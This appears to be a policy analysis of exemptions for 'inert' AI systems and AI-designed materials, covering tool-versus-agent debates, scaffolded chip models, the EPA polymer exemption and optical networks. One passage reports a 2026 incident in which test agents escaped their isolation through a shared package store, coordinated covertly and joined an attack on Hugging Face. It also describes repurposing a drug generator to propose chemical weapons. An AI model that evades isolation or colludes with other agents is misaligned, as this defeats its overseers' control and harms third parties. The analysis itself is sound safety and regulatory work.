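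Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent using two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure *P*, based on a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can always choose the summary if they can separate the calculation from the step after it, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all software of the time. Neither of the tool's instructions is to bring about an outcome in the world, so there would be no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

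*Tools versus agents*, a post about the same distinction, describes an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent might execute the first, whereas a tool would list both and leave the choice to a person. The example makes that choice unrealistically easy because the first plan is obviously wrong. A long plan with a flaw in step 40 would better test whether the person can catch mistakes.

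Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. A tool that needs more data could recommend collecting it instead of going to get it. A process for improving the tool could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. Because some people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals, Karnofsky proposed security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. This last point is a large concession from a regulator's point of view, because if the safety of tools depends on stopping people from converting them, somebody has to keep watching after release, and an exemption from review does not provide for that.

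### Specialists that stop learning

Three years later, K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to build such systems. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes that AI has become good enough to improve AI, that nobody understands its internals, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use it anyway.

Minimum description length (MDL) is the length of the shortest full description of something. Developers would have the AI produce the smallest system that can still learn whatever anyone teaches it. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest learner should contain almost none. The same goes for most facts about the world, and for any specific plan to change the world, since such a plan would have to contain many of those facts.

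The developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject, such as aerodynamics, and record what they taught it. A second round of shrinking can remove the ability to learn. The resulting specialist starts every task from the same saved version, or checkpoint, so it carries nothing over from earlier tasks. It receives tasks and returns results in fixed formats, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

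This comes close to the definition of inert AI because the specialist has fixed weights, no retained state and at least some bounds on its outputs. However, Drexler does not discuss protecting it against alteration. He also gives a more practical reason for the restarts, since a system that starts in the same state each time behaves consistently and is easier to debug. The report is a proposal without experiments, so it provides evidence that the design is coherent but not that it works.

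Drexler expected trouble at the next stage, when people combine several narrow specialists because one is of little use alone. He sketches an engineering system in which one specialist discusses requirements with the user, others generate designs, others test them in simulation, and a curator saves the best in a catalogue. Each specialist could start afresh for every task while the catalogue kept growing. Drexler calls this a narrow form of cumulative learning. In this report's terms, the catalogue is external state.

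Drexler warns of the danger of "composing safe components to build risky systems". He states that the techniques in his report cannot ensure safety by themselves. He also observes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means, so no obvious line separates a set of design tools from a planner.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied this picture to AI in general. AI would consist of many services, each performing some task, and developing new services would itself be a service. Agents would be one kind of product among others. The report treats translation as an example of a service that could be safe even at a superhuman level. But one chapter is called "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services could help bad actors or make it easier to build dangerous agents, and Drexler thought further study was needed on the conditions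 under which a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent.

An authority that exempted services one at a time would never examine the system that a customer builds from them.

### A system that only estimates probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways associated with escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Their example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot move.

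By their definition, the factory camera might have a goal. They say that an ordinary classifier, trained only to fit its data, has no preference between outcomes, but that a classifier does have one if its training artificially gives one class double weight. A supplier might well weight defects this way, because a missed defect costs more than a wasted bolt. This preference is harmless in a system that can only print two words. But goal-directedness would be an awkward criterion for an exemption, because an inspector would have to examine how the supplier trained the network, whereas memory and action channels are mostly visible in the finished product.

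Scientist AI, a proposed alternative to AI agents, has no goals and almost no means of acting on the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weighs them by fit and simplicity. Its inference machine takes a question *X* and a candidate answer *Y* and returns the probability of *Y* given *X*, averaged over the plausible theories. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, and the same input always gives the same result. It would therefore meet the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm, as long as nobody retrained it.

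Even a system without agency can affect what it predicts. For example, it might publish the probability that a bank will collapse this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and 5% is about right. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and 90% is about right too. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the collapse is if nobody ever sees the answer. That question has one correct answer, but the answer describes a world slightly different from the one in which people read it.

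The bank example also bears on bounded outputs. A bound on each output does not limit what a series of outputs can convey. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, but users can ask more than once. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one option among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a patient user can extract a complicated design from a system that outputs only one number at a time.

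Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could misuse Scientist AI to design weapons or propaganda. They also explain that someone could turn it into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, having other software carry out the answer, and including the results in the next question. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guard, which would estimate the probability of harm from each question or answer and block anything above a threshold. The guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

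Bengio and colleagues were describing a research plan, and said no one had yet shown that the underlying methods would scale. Researchers had tried those methods only on theories in particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to handle.

### Why people take the human out

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs are unstable, because anyone who has a good one gains by letting it act. Its economic argument uses Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits how much can be gained by speeding up the others. If a person's approval takes half the total time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed.

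The speed of the language model on Taalas's chip greatly increases the pressure to remove human approval. At 17,000 tokens a second, it writes a 200-token instruction in about 0.012 seconds. If a person needs 10 seconds to read and approve each instruction, removing that step makes the process about 850 times faster. On hardware that took 10 seconds to write each instruction, removing it would double the speed. Human approval therefore slows the process by a larger factor on faster chips, even when the model is the same.

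Branwen's other argument is that agents will tend to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next will tend to learn more from the same effort than one that can't. A bolt camera that could turn the bolt over would catch defects that a fixed camera misses. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. The proof holds if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it only concerns performance. It is a good reason to expect customers to prefer agents, but not a reason for a regulator to prefer them.

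Karnofsky had supposed that advising people was the natural way for software to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software acts without anyone's approval. People mostly notice the programs that involve them in decisions, but a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver approving each change.

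Drexler disagrees with much of this. In his 2019 report, he argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding or monitoring it, which people can do from outside the fast loop. Both authors may be right about different decisions. A company can leave strategy to people and still let software approve every refund, which would already give the software an action channel.

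Developments since then support Branwen's view, at least for general models. By early 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. The pressure towards agency is weaker for narrow products, since a bolt camera could do little more than it already does, but it exists there too, as when the plant installed the gate to save a worker's wages.

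### Harm through advice

Human approval has limits as a safeguard because people often cannot check what they approve. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. An accurate explanation of that prediction may be a calculation too large for any human to verify. Similarly, the full explanation for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user must then either trust the answer or give up most of its benefit.

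Trust in a tool also tends to grow. Branwen argues that the more people rely on a tool, the less they check its answers, and that people who rarely check eventually lose the skill. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were for a time stronger than computers alone. By Branwen's account, games around 2007 were increasingly decided by the humans' errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

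In a hypothetical case, a frozen tool gives wrong advice 2% of the time and its user catches 90% of the errors, so 0.2% of its answers are wrong and go uncaught. A year later, the user trusts the tool and checks only one answer in ten. The user now catches just 9% of the errors, and the share of uncaught wrong answers rises to 1.82%, about nine times as high as before. The model has not changed, but safety also depended on the user's checking, which freezing the model does not keep constant.

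Advice can also do harm even when each piece of it is good. Branwen mentions complaints that navigation programs worsen traffic in places such as Los Angeles, and gives Braess's paradox as a theoretical reason why they could. In the standard textbook version, 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

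Now a program shows every driver a very short link that lets them take both narrow roads. A narrow road takes at most 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, which is less than 45, so the link is always the faster choice. Everyone takes it, and every journey now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since that would take 85 minutes.

A frozen program with no memory that only displays routes is harmless in one car but could cause harm when many cars use it. A regulator who tested a single copy would find excellent advice but would not learn how many drivers follow it, much as a chemist who tested one plastic tray would not learn how many people eat from such trays.

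Advice may also be persuasive rather than good. Drexler distinguishes two ways to train an adviser. The developer can reward it for what happens after it gives the advice, but then wording that gets the client to comply is rewarded as much as a better plan. Or the developer can score each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, so that persuasion adds nothing to the score. Drexler argues that the best advice therefore need not manipulate anyone, but adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons. If a model has learned to write such messages, freezing it would preserve that tendency.

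### The chip's language model in a scaffold

The difference between a model and an arrangement is plainest with a language model built into a chip. Suppose a small firm buys a server with a hard-wired chip whose adapters the maker has permanently disabled. At first an employee types questions and reads the answers. Then someone writes a short program that gives the model a goal, "get the overdue invoices paid", and a list of commands it may use. The model now outputs a command to list the unpaid invoices, and the program runs it and adds the list to the next input. The model then outputs an email to a customer, which the program sends. At the end of the day the program saves a summary, which it puts at the top of the first input the next morning.

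| Property | Chip with a screen | Chip in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Kept | Kept |
| No retained state | Kept, if the server clears each conversation | Lost: the summary carries over from day to day |
| No action channel | Kept: an employee reads the text | Lost: the program sends emails and runs commands |
| Bounded outputs | Missing from the start, since the chip can write any text | Still missing, and some of the text now works as commands |
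| Physical integrity | Kept for the model | Kept for the chip only: anyone who runs the server can edit the program |

Adding the scaffold removes two properties and limits a third to one component. The chip's attestation would return the same hash before and after the scaffold was added, and every test an inspector ran on the chip itself would also give the same results.

How much the scaffold adds depends on the model. If a small model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step it would succeed 82% of the time, so a modest improvement in the model can turn a useless agent into a useful one. A fast model can make up for some of its unreliability by retrying. If the program can tell whether an attempt has succeeded, and attempts fail independently, ten tries at 36% each give about a 99% chance of at least one success.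 At 0.012 seconds per step, ten tries take less than three seconds. In practice the failures would not be independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and some actions, such as emailing a customer, allow only one try.

A maker could make the conversion harder by selling the chip only inside a device with its own keyboard and screen and no data port, and by limiting the output to about 5 tokens a second, roughly reading speed. An owner could still point a camera at the screen, but the loop would run about 3,400 times slower than on the bare chip. The expansion card that Taalas sells has no such limits, and its buyers want it for the speed. An exemption would have to apply to the finished device, including its speed limit and its lack of a data port.

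The strongest evidence of what tools and shared state can add comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, which they needed to install programs. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

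These agents were not given a shared memory, but they made one out of a tool that served another purpose. About ten hours after the message board opened, a newly arrived agent found it, received a file of research from an earlier agent, and went on to direct hundreds of others. This was a test, not a training run, so the weights were presumably fixed throughout, and what the agents learned from each other was in the shared memory.

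This was one incident, involving very capable models that their developer was running as agents, and METR relied for much of the reading on AI systems that it calls often unreliable. It doesn't show that bolt cameras will conspire. The narrower lesson for an exemption is that "no retained state" has to cover every place the system can write to and later read from, including places that nobody thinks of as memory.

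### The molecule generator

The frozen molecule generator fails in a different way, because it can keep every property and still be dangerous. Its weights never change, it remembers nothing, and it shows its user a string of characters. A maker could seal it in tamper-responsive hardware. Even its outputs are literally bounded, since each one is a valid chemical structure and chemists can define the set of valid structures in advance, but that set includes nerve agents.

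*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately set a drug-discovery system to design harmful molecules. The system ordinarily avoided molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Once the researchers changed it to favour them, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof", and as a wake-up call for companies that use AI to look for drugs.

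Nobody made any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the generator, but not whether the new structures were as toxic as predicted. Making a weapon from a structure also takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control, and anybody looking for a known chemical weapon can find its structure without AI. The added danger may therefore have been modest in 2022. But the generator had no memory of its own to exploit and no way to act, and this made no difference to the result.

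Physical integrity would have helped a little, because the researchers could not have reversed a preference against toxicity that the maker had locked inside a sealed device. But the generator in this test case lets users request properties, and some harmful requests might look like ordinary ones. The seal also could not control how a buyer's own software sorted the results.

Later work has extended the concern from chemistry to biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reviews models trained on biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, and finds that a model that helps design a treatment can often help design something harmful. It also reports that predictions from such models increasingly replace some laboratory trial and error. Laboratory work is a large part of turning a design into a weapon, so if models shorten that work, a design becomes more dangerous even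 though the system that produced it still cannot act. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) accordingly approaches the problem through the models' capabilities.

The definition of bounded outputs therefore needs to be stricter. The maker must be able to describe the set of possible outputs, and somebody must also have good reason to think that every output in the set, and any series of them, is reasonably harmless in a user's hands. The camera meets this definition easily, because a list of "pass" and "reject" labels contains information only about bolts. A general molecule generator does not meet it, and it is hard to see how a filter could fix this. Many useful medicines are toxic at some dose, and the filter would have to rely on predictions for molecules that no one has ever made.

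Restricting what the generator knows may work better. Drexler suggests teaching a specialist only what its job requires. Developers could, for example, train a generator on one family of industrial plastics and give it an output format that cannot express anything else. Drexler warns that it can be hard to judge what a system might infer from what it knows. But if the format allowed only a few dozen approved building blocks, chemists could at least examine the blocks and the ways they combine, which nobody can do for all possible molecules.

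## Materials designed by AI and materials that compute

A plastic that an AI model proposes contains no part of the model, so a regulator cannot usefully test it for the five properties. The regulator could still treat it differently from other plastics because AI proposed it. Whether that makes sense depends on how AI's proposals differ from what chemists find without AI.

### How many of the new materials are new

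In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's GNoME model had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. On the same day, the team at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new compounds.

Chemists objected to both claims. In a critique quoted by The Stack, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri called GNoME's output "a list of proposed compounds" and reserved the word "material" for a compound with some useful function. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explained in *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked 40 reported successes and could confirm 36.

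Much of the dispute over novelty concerns disorder. In a disordered crystal, similar elements share positions at random, instead of each position belonging to one element. Prediction software usually treats crystals as ordered, so it can list the ordered version of a compound as new when chemists have long made the compound in disordered form. According to *Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026), critics found that this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the 43 compounds A-Lab claimed. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds the same problem in the output of newer models.

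Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, took 10,000 crystals from each of five generative models and kept those that were chemically plausible and close to stable. They then tried to reproduce each one by swapping elements in a crystal from the training data, as chemists have long done to find new compounds, and letting the structure settle. Depending on the model, 81% to 92% were copies or simple substitutions. The figure was even higher, 94%, for crystals from the same database that the models had not trained on.

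Predicting a compound now takes much less work than making it. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and identified 68,000 likely superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. They made and verified four. The best of these superconducts only within 6.5 degrees of absolute zero, whereas the plain metal niobium does so within about 9.

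Other groups report higher success rates with shorter lists of candidates. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, chose 16 predicted compounds that looked easy to make and made seven of them in three days. General language models can also search for materials. The start-up Discovered Materials tested seven models in its *Material Discovery Bench* (2026). The best model found, by calculation, an average of four new insulating materials per run. Only one material across all seven models had a plausible route to production.

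*AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026) reports that Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in physics for work on graphene, recently said he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery. It also quotes Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University, who said that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop may now take between six months and three years. The two remarks are compatible, because AI can shorten the search for a better version of a familiar alloy even if it has not found anything comparable to graphene.

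### Whether the origin should matter

Two samples of the same polymer, one designed by a chemist and the other by an AI model, would have the same effects in a lung or a river, and a regulator could not tell them apart in a laboratory. To learn whether AI was used, the regulator would have to rely on the company's account of how it developed the polymer, and most companies will soon use AI somewhere in that process.

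The best evidence on whether AI's proposals are unusual comes from Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*. They grouped 167,500 known crystals into families with similar structures, then checked how often later discoveries belonged to families known by 2010. About 61% of the crystals that experimenters later reported belonged to those families, compared with 36% of a public sample from GNoME. The share was also 36% for theoretical crystals in the Materials Project, a database built largely with older computing methods. Crystals that exist only on a computer were therefore less likely to belong to known families than crystals that somebody has made, whether or not AI proposed them.

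However, none of the 5,000 crystals in GNoME's sample had the same chemical formula as anything in the experimental record since 1980, while about 22% of the Materials Project's theoretical crystals did. The sample is a selection, so this may not hold for all of GNoME's output. The difference matters because regulators often judge a new chemical by comparing it with similar, already-tested ones. A regulator worried about unfamiliar substances could therefore ask every applicant how close its substance is to a tested one.

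A better argument for paying attention to AI is that it can quickly find harmful materials that meet an exemption's criteria. A company can tell a model to search only among recipes that meet those criteria. If a harmful feature improves the product and the criteria don't exclude it, a search through millions of recipes is likely to find it. A team of chemists could do the same, but more slowly. The remedy is to improve the criteria and make developers screen for harm as well as performance. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (2025), a review of more than 50 models, recommends building limits on toxicity and end-of-life waste into the search itself.

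### The American exemption for polymers

In the United States, a company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. Many polymers are exempt. A polymer is made of long molecules, each a chain of smaller units called monomers. Long molecules do not easily pass through skin, the gut wall and cell membranes, so the body absorbs little of them.

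The EPA created the exemption in 1984. By the time the agency revised the rule in 1995, it had reviewed more than 2,000 polymers submitted under the first version. Since then, companies have not had to notify the agency before making a qualifying polymer. The exemption is meant to free reviewers for riskier substances, according to the EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. About 34% of the notices filed before the 1995 change would have qualified.

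The limits below come from the regulation, 40 CFR 723.250, as printed in J. J. Keller's *723.250 Polymers* (2024). A dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom, and a water molecule weighs 18 daltons.

| Average molecular weight | Share by weight below 500 daltons | Share by weight below 1,000 daltons | Reactive chemical groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to just under 10,000 daltons | Under 10% | Under 25% | Restricted |
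| 10,000 daltons or more | Under 2% | Under 5% | No specific limit |

A polyester can also qualify if its maker uses only ingredients from a fixed list, which includes soybean oil and benzoic acid.

Some polymers are excluded even if their molecules are large enough. A polymer is excluded if its maker designs it to break down substantially, or should expect it to, because its long chains would turn into the small molecules that the weight limits keep out. The exemption also excludes most positively charged polymers, polymers containing elements outside a permitted list, and heavy polymers that absorb their own weight in water. A polymer is also excluded if more than 2% of it comes from an ingredient that is neither on the EPA's inventory of existing chemicals nor covered by another exemption.

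The company decides for itself whether its polymer qualifies, as a food company can with an ingredient it declares GRAS. It certifies this when production starts and keeps the evidence for five years. By January 31 of the next year, it must send the EPA a report with its name, contact details and the number of exempt polymers it made for the first time in the previous year. The report does not identify the polymers.

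### What went wrong with fluorinated polymers

The 1995 revision also admitted polymers containing fluorine bound to carbon. The best information at the time suggested that these polymers were stable and would not pose an unreasonable risk. The carbon-fluorine bond is among the strongest in organic chemistry, which makes them good at repelling water, oil and stains.

In 1999 the manufacturer 3M gave the EPA preliminary reports that PFOS, a fluorinated chemical, was widespread in people and wildlife. The agency came to suspect that exempt polymers could release similar chemicals. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notification Exemption for Polymers* (2010), sunlight, microbes or incomplete burning can break down a polymer but leave its fluorinated part intact. That part then persists in the environment, can build up in living things and may be highly toxic.

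The agency proposed in 2006 to exclude these polymers and did so in 2010. The exclusion covered even short fluorinated chains because the agency had too little information to say what length would be safe. Companies already making such polymers under the exemption could continue until January 2012, about 12 years after 3M's first reports.

The EPA considered the exclusion for polymers that break down but judged these polymers stable, and tests over a few weeks would probably have supported that judgment. Its mistake was to assume that polymers stable in ordinary use would stay stable over the whole life of the product, including incineration.

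### The AI-designed polymer

AI-designed polymers already exist. In 2025, researchers at MIT and Duke University used a neural network to search for ferrocenes, small molecules with an iron atom at the centre, that would make plastic harder to tear. When they used one to link the chains of an acrylic plastic, the result was about four times as tough as the same plastic made with ordinary ferrocene.

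Suppose the company in the test case sells something similar. All the numbers here are invented. By weight, 97% of its polymer consists of chains of 40,000 daltons, 2% of fragments of 800 daltons and 1% of fragments of 400. The regulation uses the number average, which counts every molecule equally however much it weighs. With *w* for each share by weight and *M* for the matching molecular weight, it is

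1 ÷ Σ(*w*/*M*) = 1 ÷ (0.97/40,000 + 0.02/800 + 0.01/400) ≈ 13,500 daltons.

The fragments make up only 3% of the weight, but there are so many of them that they lower the average by two-thirds. The polymer still falls in the heavier category and meets that category's limits, with 1% below 500 daltons and 3% below 1,000.

The unit the model suggested is new, so it is not on the EPA's inventory. It makes up 1.5% of the polymer, which is below the 2% limit for unlisted ingredients. The unit weighs 500 daltons, of which the iron atom accounts for 56, or about 11%, so the polymer is about 0.17% iron. That is just below the 0.20% that the regulation allows for iron and certain other elements combined. If the polymer passes the remaining tests, the company may start production without telling anyone. Small changes to the recipe would alter the result.

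| Change to the recipe | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| The new unit rises from 1.5% to 2.5% | Lost: too much of an unlisted ingredient, and about 0.28% iron |
| Fragments of 400 daltons rise from 1% to 3%, with fewer long chains | The average drops to about 8,100 daltons, so the limits on reactive groups apply |
| The model adds links that break down in compost | Lost: the polymer is designed to degrade |
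| The model adds fluorinated side chains to repel water | Lost since 2010, but possible under the 1995 rule |

The polymer in the second row has 3% of its weight below 500 daltons, which would exceed the limit for heavy polymers. Oddly, the extra fragments also move it into the lighter category, where up to 10% is acceptable. The restrictions on reactive groups compensate for this looser limit, provided that the company checks them.

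None of these tests depends on whether a chemist or a model designed the polymer. If the polymer fails them, the company can file an ordinary notice. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review (EPA 2014). A later rule made fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS ineligible for that exemption, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

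### Polymers and nanomaterials in Europe

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, is less strict about polymers and exempts them all from registration, with no minimum molecular weight beyond the definition of a polymer. The maker must instead ensure that a monomer is registered if it makes up at least 2% of the polymer and amounts to a tonne or more a year. The company's new monomer unit makes up 1.5%, so this duty would not apply to it. Authorities can still restrict a dangerous polymer, and the European Commission has considered requiring registration for some types for years.

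REACH covers particle size more fully. Since 2020, companies that register a substance have had to supply separate information on its nanoforms, in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A substance that is harmless as a lump may behave differently as a chemically identical fine powder. The nanoform requirements apply only to substances that are registered, so a polymer sold as nanoparticles seems to avoid them.

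In 2023 the EU also restricted microplastics, meaning small solid polymer particles that companies add to products such as cosmetics. The restriction leaves out polymers that dissolve or biodegrade, because it is meant to keep lasting particles out of the environment. The American exemption takes roughly the opposite approach and excludes polymers that break down. Both positions are reasonable, because polymers can accumulate if they never break down and may release harmful small molecules if they do.

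### Chemically inert and still harmful

Asbestos is harmful partly because it is inert. This group of silicate minerals resists heat, acid and decay, which made it popular for insulation and brake linings. When people breathe in the fibres, immune cells cannot fully engulf the longer ones, which are also too durable to dissolve. These fibres can stay in the lungs for decades and cause lasting inflammation. Lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, often appear 20 to 40 years after exposure.

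A test for chemical reactivity would have done little to predict this, because the shape and durability of the fibres matter so much. Physical form can matter for plastics too. Nylon is harmless in clothes and carpets, but in 1998 David Kern and colleagues described a lung disease among workers at nylon flocking plants, where the air contained tiny fragments of it.

The EPA believes there is "an exceedingly low probability" that heavy, insoluble polymers as a class will cause unreasonable harm. But it warns that very fine particles are much more toxic to the lungs than larger particles of the same material, and it typically recommends respirators or other controls for people who work with the fine particles. The polymer exemption sets no limit on particle size.

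The legal use of "inert" can also mislead. In pesticide law, an "inert ingredient" is one that is not there to kill the pest. Federal pesticide regulations (eCFR) excuse some polymers used as inert ingredients from residue limits if they meet the criteria of the polymer exemption. Since 1997 the EPA has encouraged companies to write "other ingredients" instead of "inert ingredients" on labels, because consumers took "inert" to mean harmless.

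Under chemical safety law, regulators have also found it hard to remove an inert but harmful material already in use. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* reports that the judges acknowledged the hazards but found too little evidence to justify a total ban. In June 2026 the EPA was still asking for data on asbestos in old buildings, according to a list of regulatory notices from IHMM, an institute that certifies hazardous materials managers.

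### More candidates for the same reviewers

The EPA was already late with its reviews before AI had much effect on them. It had 571 new-chemical submissions waiting on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January, and it regularly misses its 90-day deadline (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, counts differently but finds about 92% of active cases overdue. The head of the agency's chemicals office blames the previous administration (Kelleher, *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms*, 2026). A Senate draft bill from February is meant to speed up reviews (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026).

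The agency will not have to review all 68,000 candidate superconductors, because a company has to notify it only when it wants to manufacture a substance commercially. Laboratory work is still the main bottleneck. But the agency's queue shrank by only 13 submissions in five months, a rate of about 31 a year. If AI led companies to file even 31 more submissions a year, the queue would stop shrinking.

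An exemption relieves this pressure but also gives companies a reason to favor exempt polymers. The longer the queue, the more a company gains by telling its model to look only for those. Mistakes in the exemption criteria then affect more products. If companies launch 50 exempt polymers a year, 2% of them are dangerous, and nobody finds out for 15 years, 15 dangerous polymers will be on the market by then. If AI raises launches to 500 a year, there will be 150. The EPA's annual reports do not name these polymers, and the easiest improvement would be to have companies name each exempt polymer in the report they already send.

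A regulator could also exempt the products and restrict the machines that design or make them. This idea is familiar from molecular manufacturing, the proposed construction of goods from individual molecules. In 1986 Drexler suggested distributing limited machines that could make useful products but not copies of themselves. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories need no self-replicating machines, and that building a dangerous self-replicator "can and should be prohibited". A part removed from such a factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb, according to the press release in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). For AI-designed materials, a regulator could similarly allow a plastic under chemicals law and separately review the molecule generator that designed it. This works only if the product cannot do what the machine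 does, which is true of a plastic but not of a chip that holds a language model.

### Layers that compute with light

Some materials do contain a model, in the sense that their shape carries out a trained calculation. The best-known type is the diffractive optical network. Light slows down in plastic, so a wave that passes through a thick spot falls behind one that passes through a thin spot. For a spot of thickness *h*, the delay, measured as an angle in the wave's cycle, is

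*φ* = 2π(*n* − 1)*h*/*λ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength and *n* is the refractive index, which measures how much the plastic slows the light. Beyond the layer, light from each spot spreads out and overlaps with light from the others. Waves that arrive in step add up, and waves that arrive out of step cancel.

A designer simulates several such layers on a computer, with a detector behind them for each possible answer. Training works as it does for an ordinary network, except that it adjusts thicknesses instead of stored numbers. It continues until most of the light from a handwritten 3, for example, lands on the detector for 3. The designer then prints the layers. The calculation happens as light passes through them and needs no power beyond the light and the detectors.

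Xing Lin, Aydogan Ozcan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, demonstrated this in 2018 with five 3D-printed layers, each 8 centimetres wide. They used terahertz waves, which are about three-quarters of a millimetre long, so an ordinary printer could make fine enough details. In simulation the network recognized 91.75% of handwritten digits. The printed version recognized 88% of 50 digits that the simulation had classified correctly. The loss came partly from imperfect printing and alignment.

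A stack of plastic layers can transform light only linearly, a limit most neural networks don't have. Each layer and each gap is a linear step, and a series of linear steps is equivalent to a single one. If *u* describes the incoming light waves, the waves at the detectors are therefore *Au*, where *A* is a fixed table of numbers, and each detector records the square of the wave's size, |*Au*|². Electronic networks get much of their power from non-linear steps between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Adding plastic layers can improve *A*, but it can't turn the stack into a language model.

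Later systems get around the limit by adding electronics. In 2024 Kaixuan Wei and colleagues built a flat lens that does most of a network's arithmetic before the light reaches the camera's sensor, and a small electronic network does the rest. The system sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with about 73% accuracy, while the best electronic networks exceed 99%. In 2025 Ozcan's group described in Nature an optical system that generates images. A small digital network turns random numbers into a light pattern, and an optical decoder turns the pattern into a picture, such as a digit or a painting in the style of Van Gogh. The decoder can be reconfigured, so this more capable system is no longer fixed by construction.

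### What a fixed shape prevents

A printed stack with simple detectors has nearly all five properties. No software update can change the thickness of its layers, it has no memory, and its output is a few levels of brightness. It cannot act unless someone connects the detectors to a machine. An inspector could measure the layers and compare them with the approved design, which is harder with a model hard-wired into a chip.

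But the owner can measure them too, and print altered copies. Swapping a layer, adding one or using a different wavelength changes the calculation. Someone could also swap the wires from the "pass" and "reject" detectors without touching the plastic. The stack would need to be sealed in a case with the light source and the detectors.

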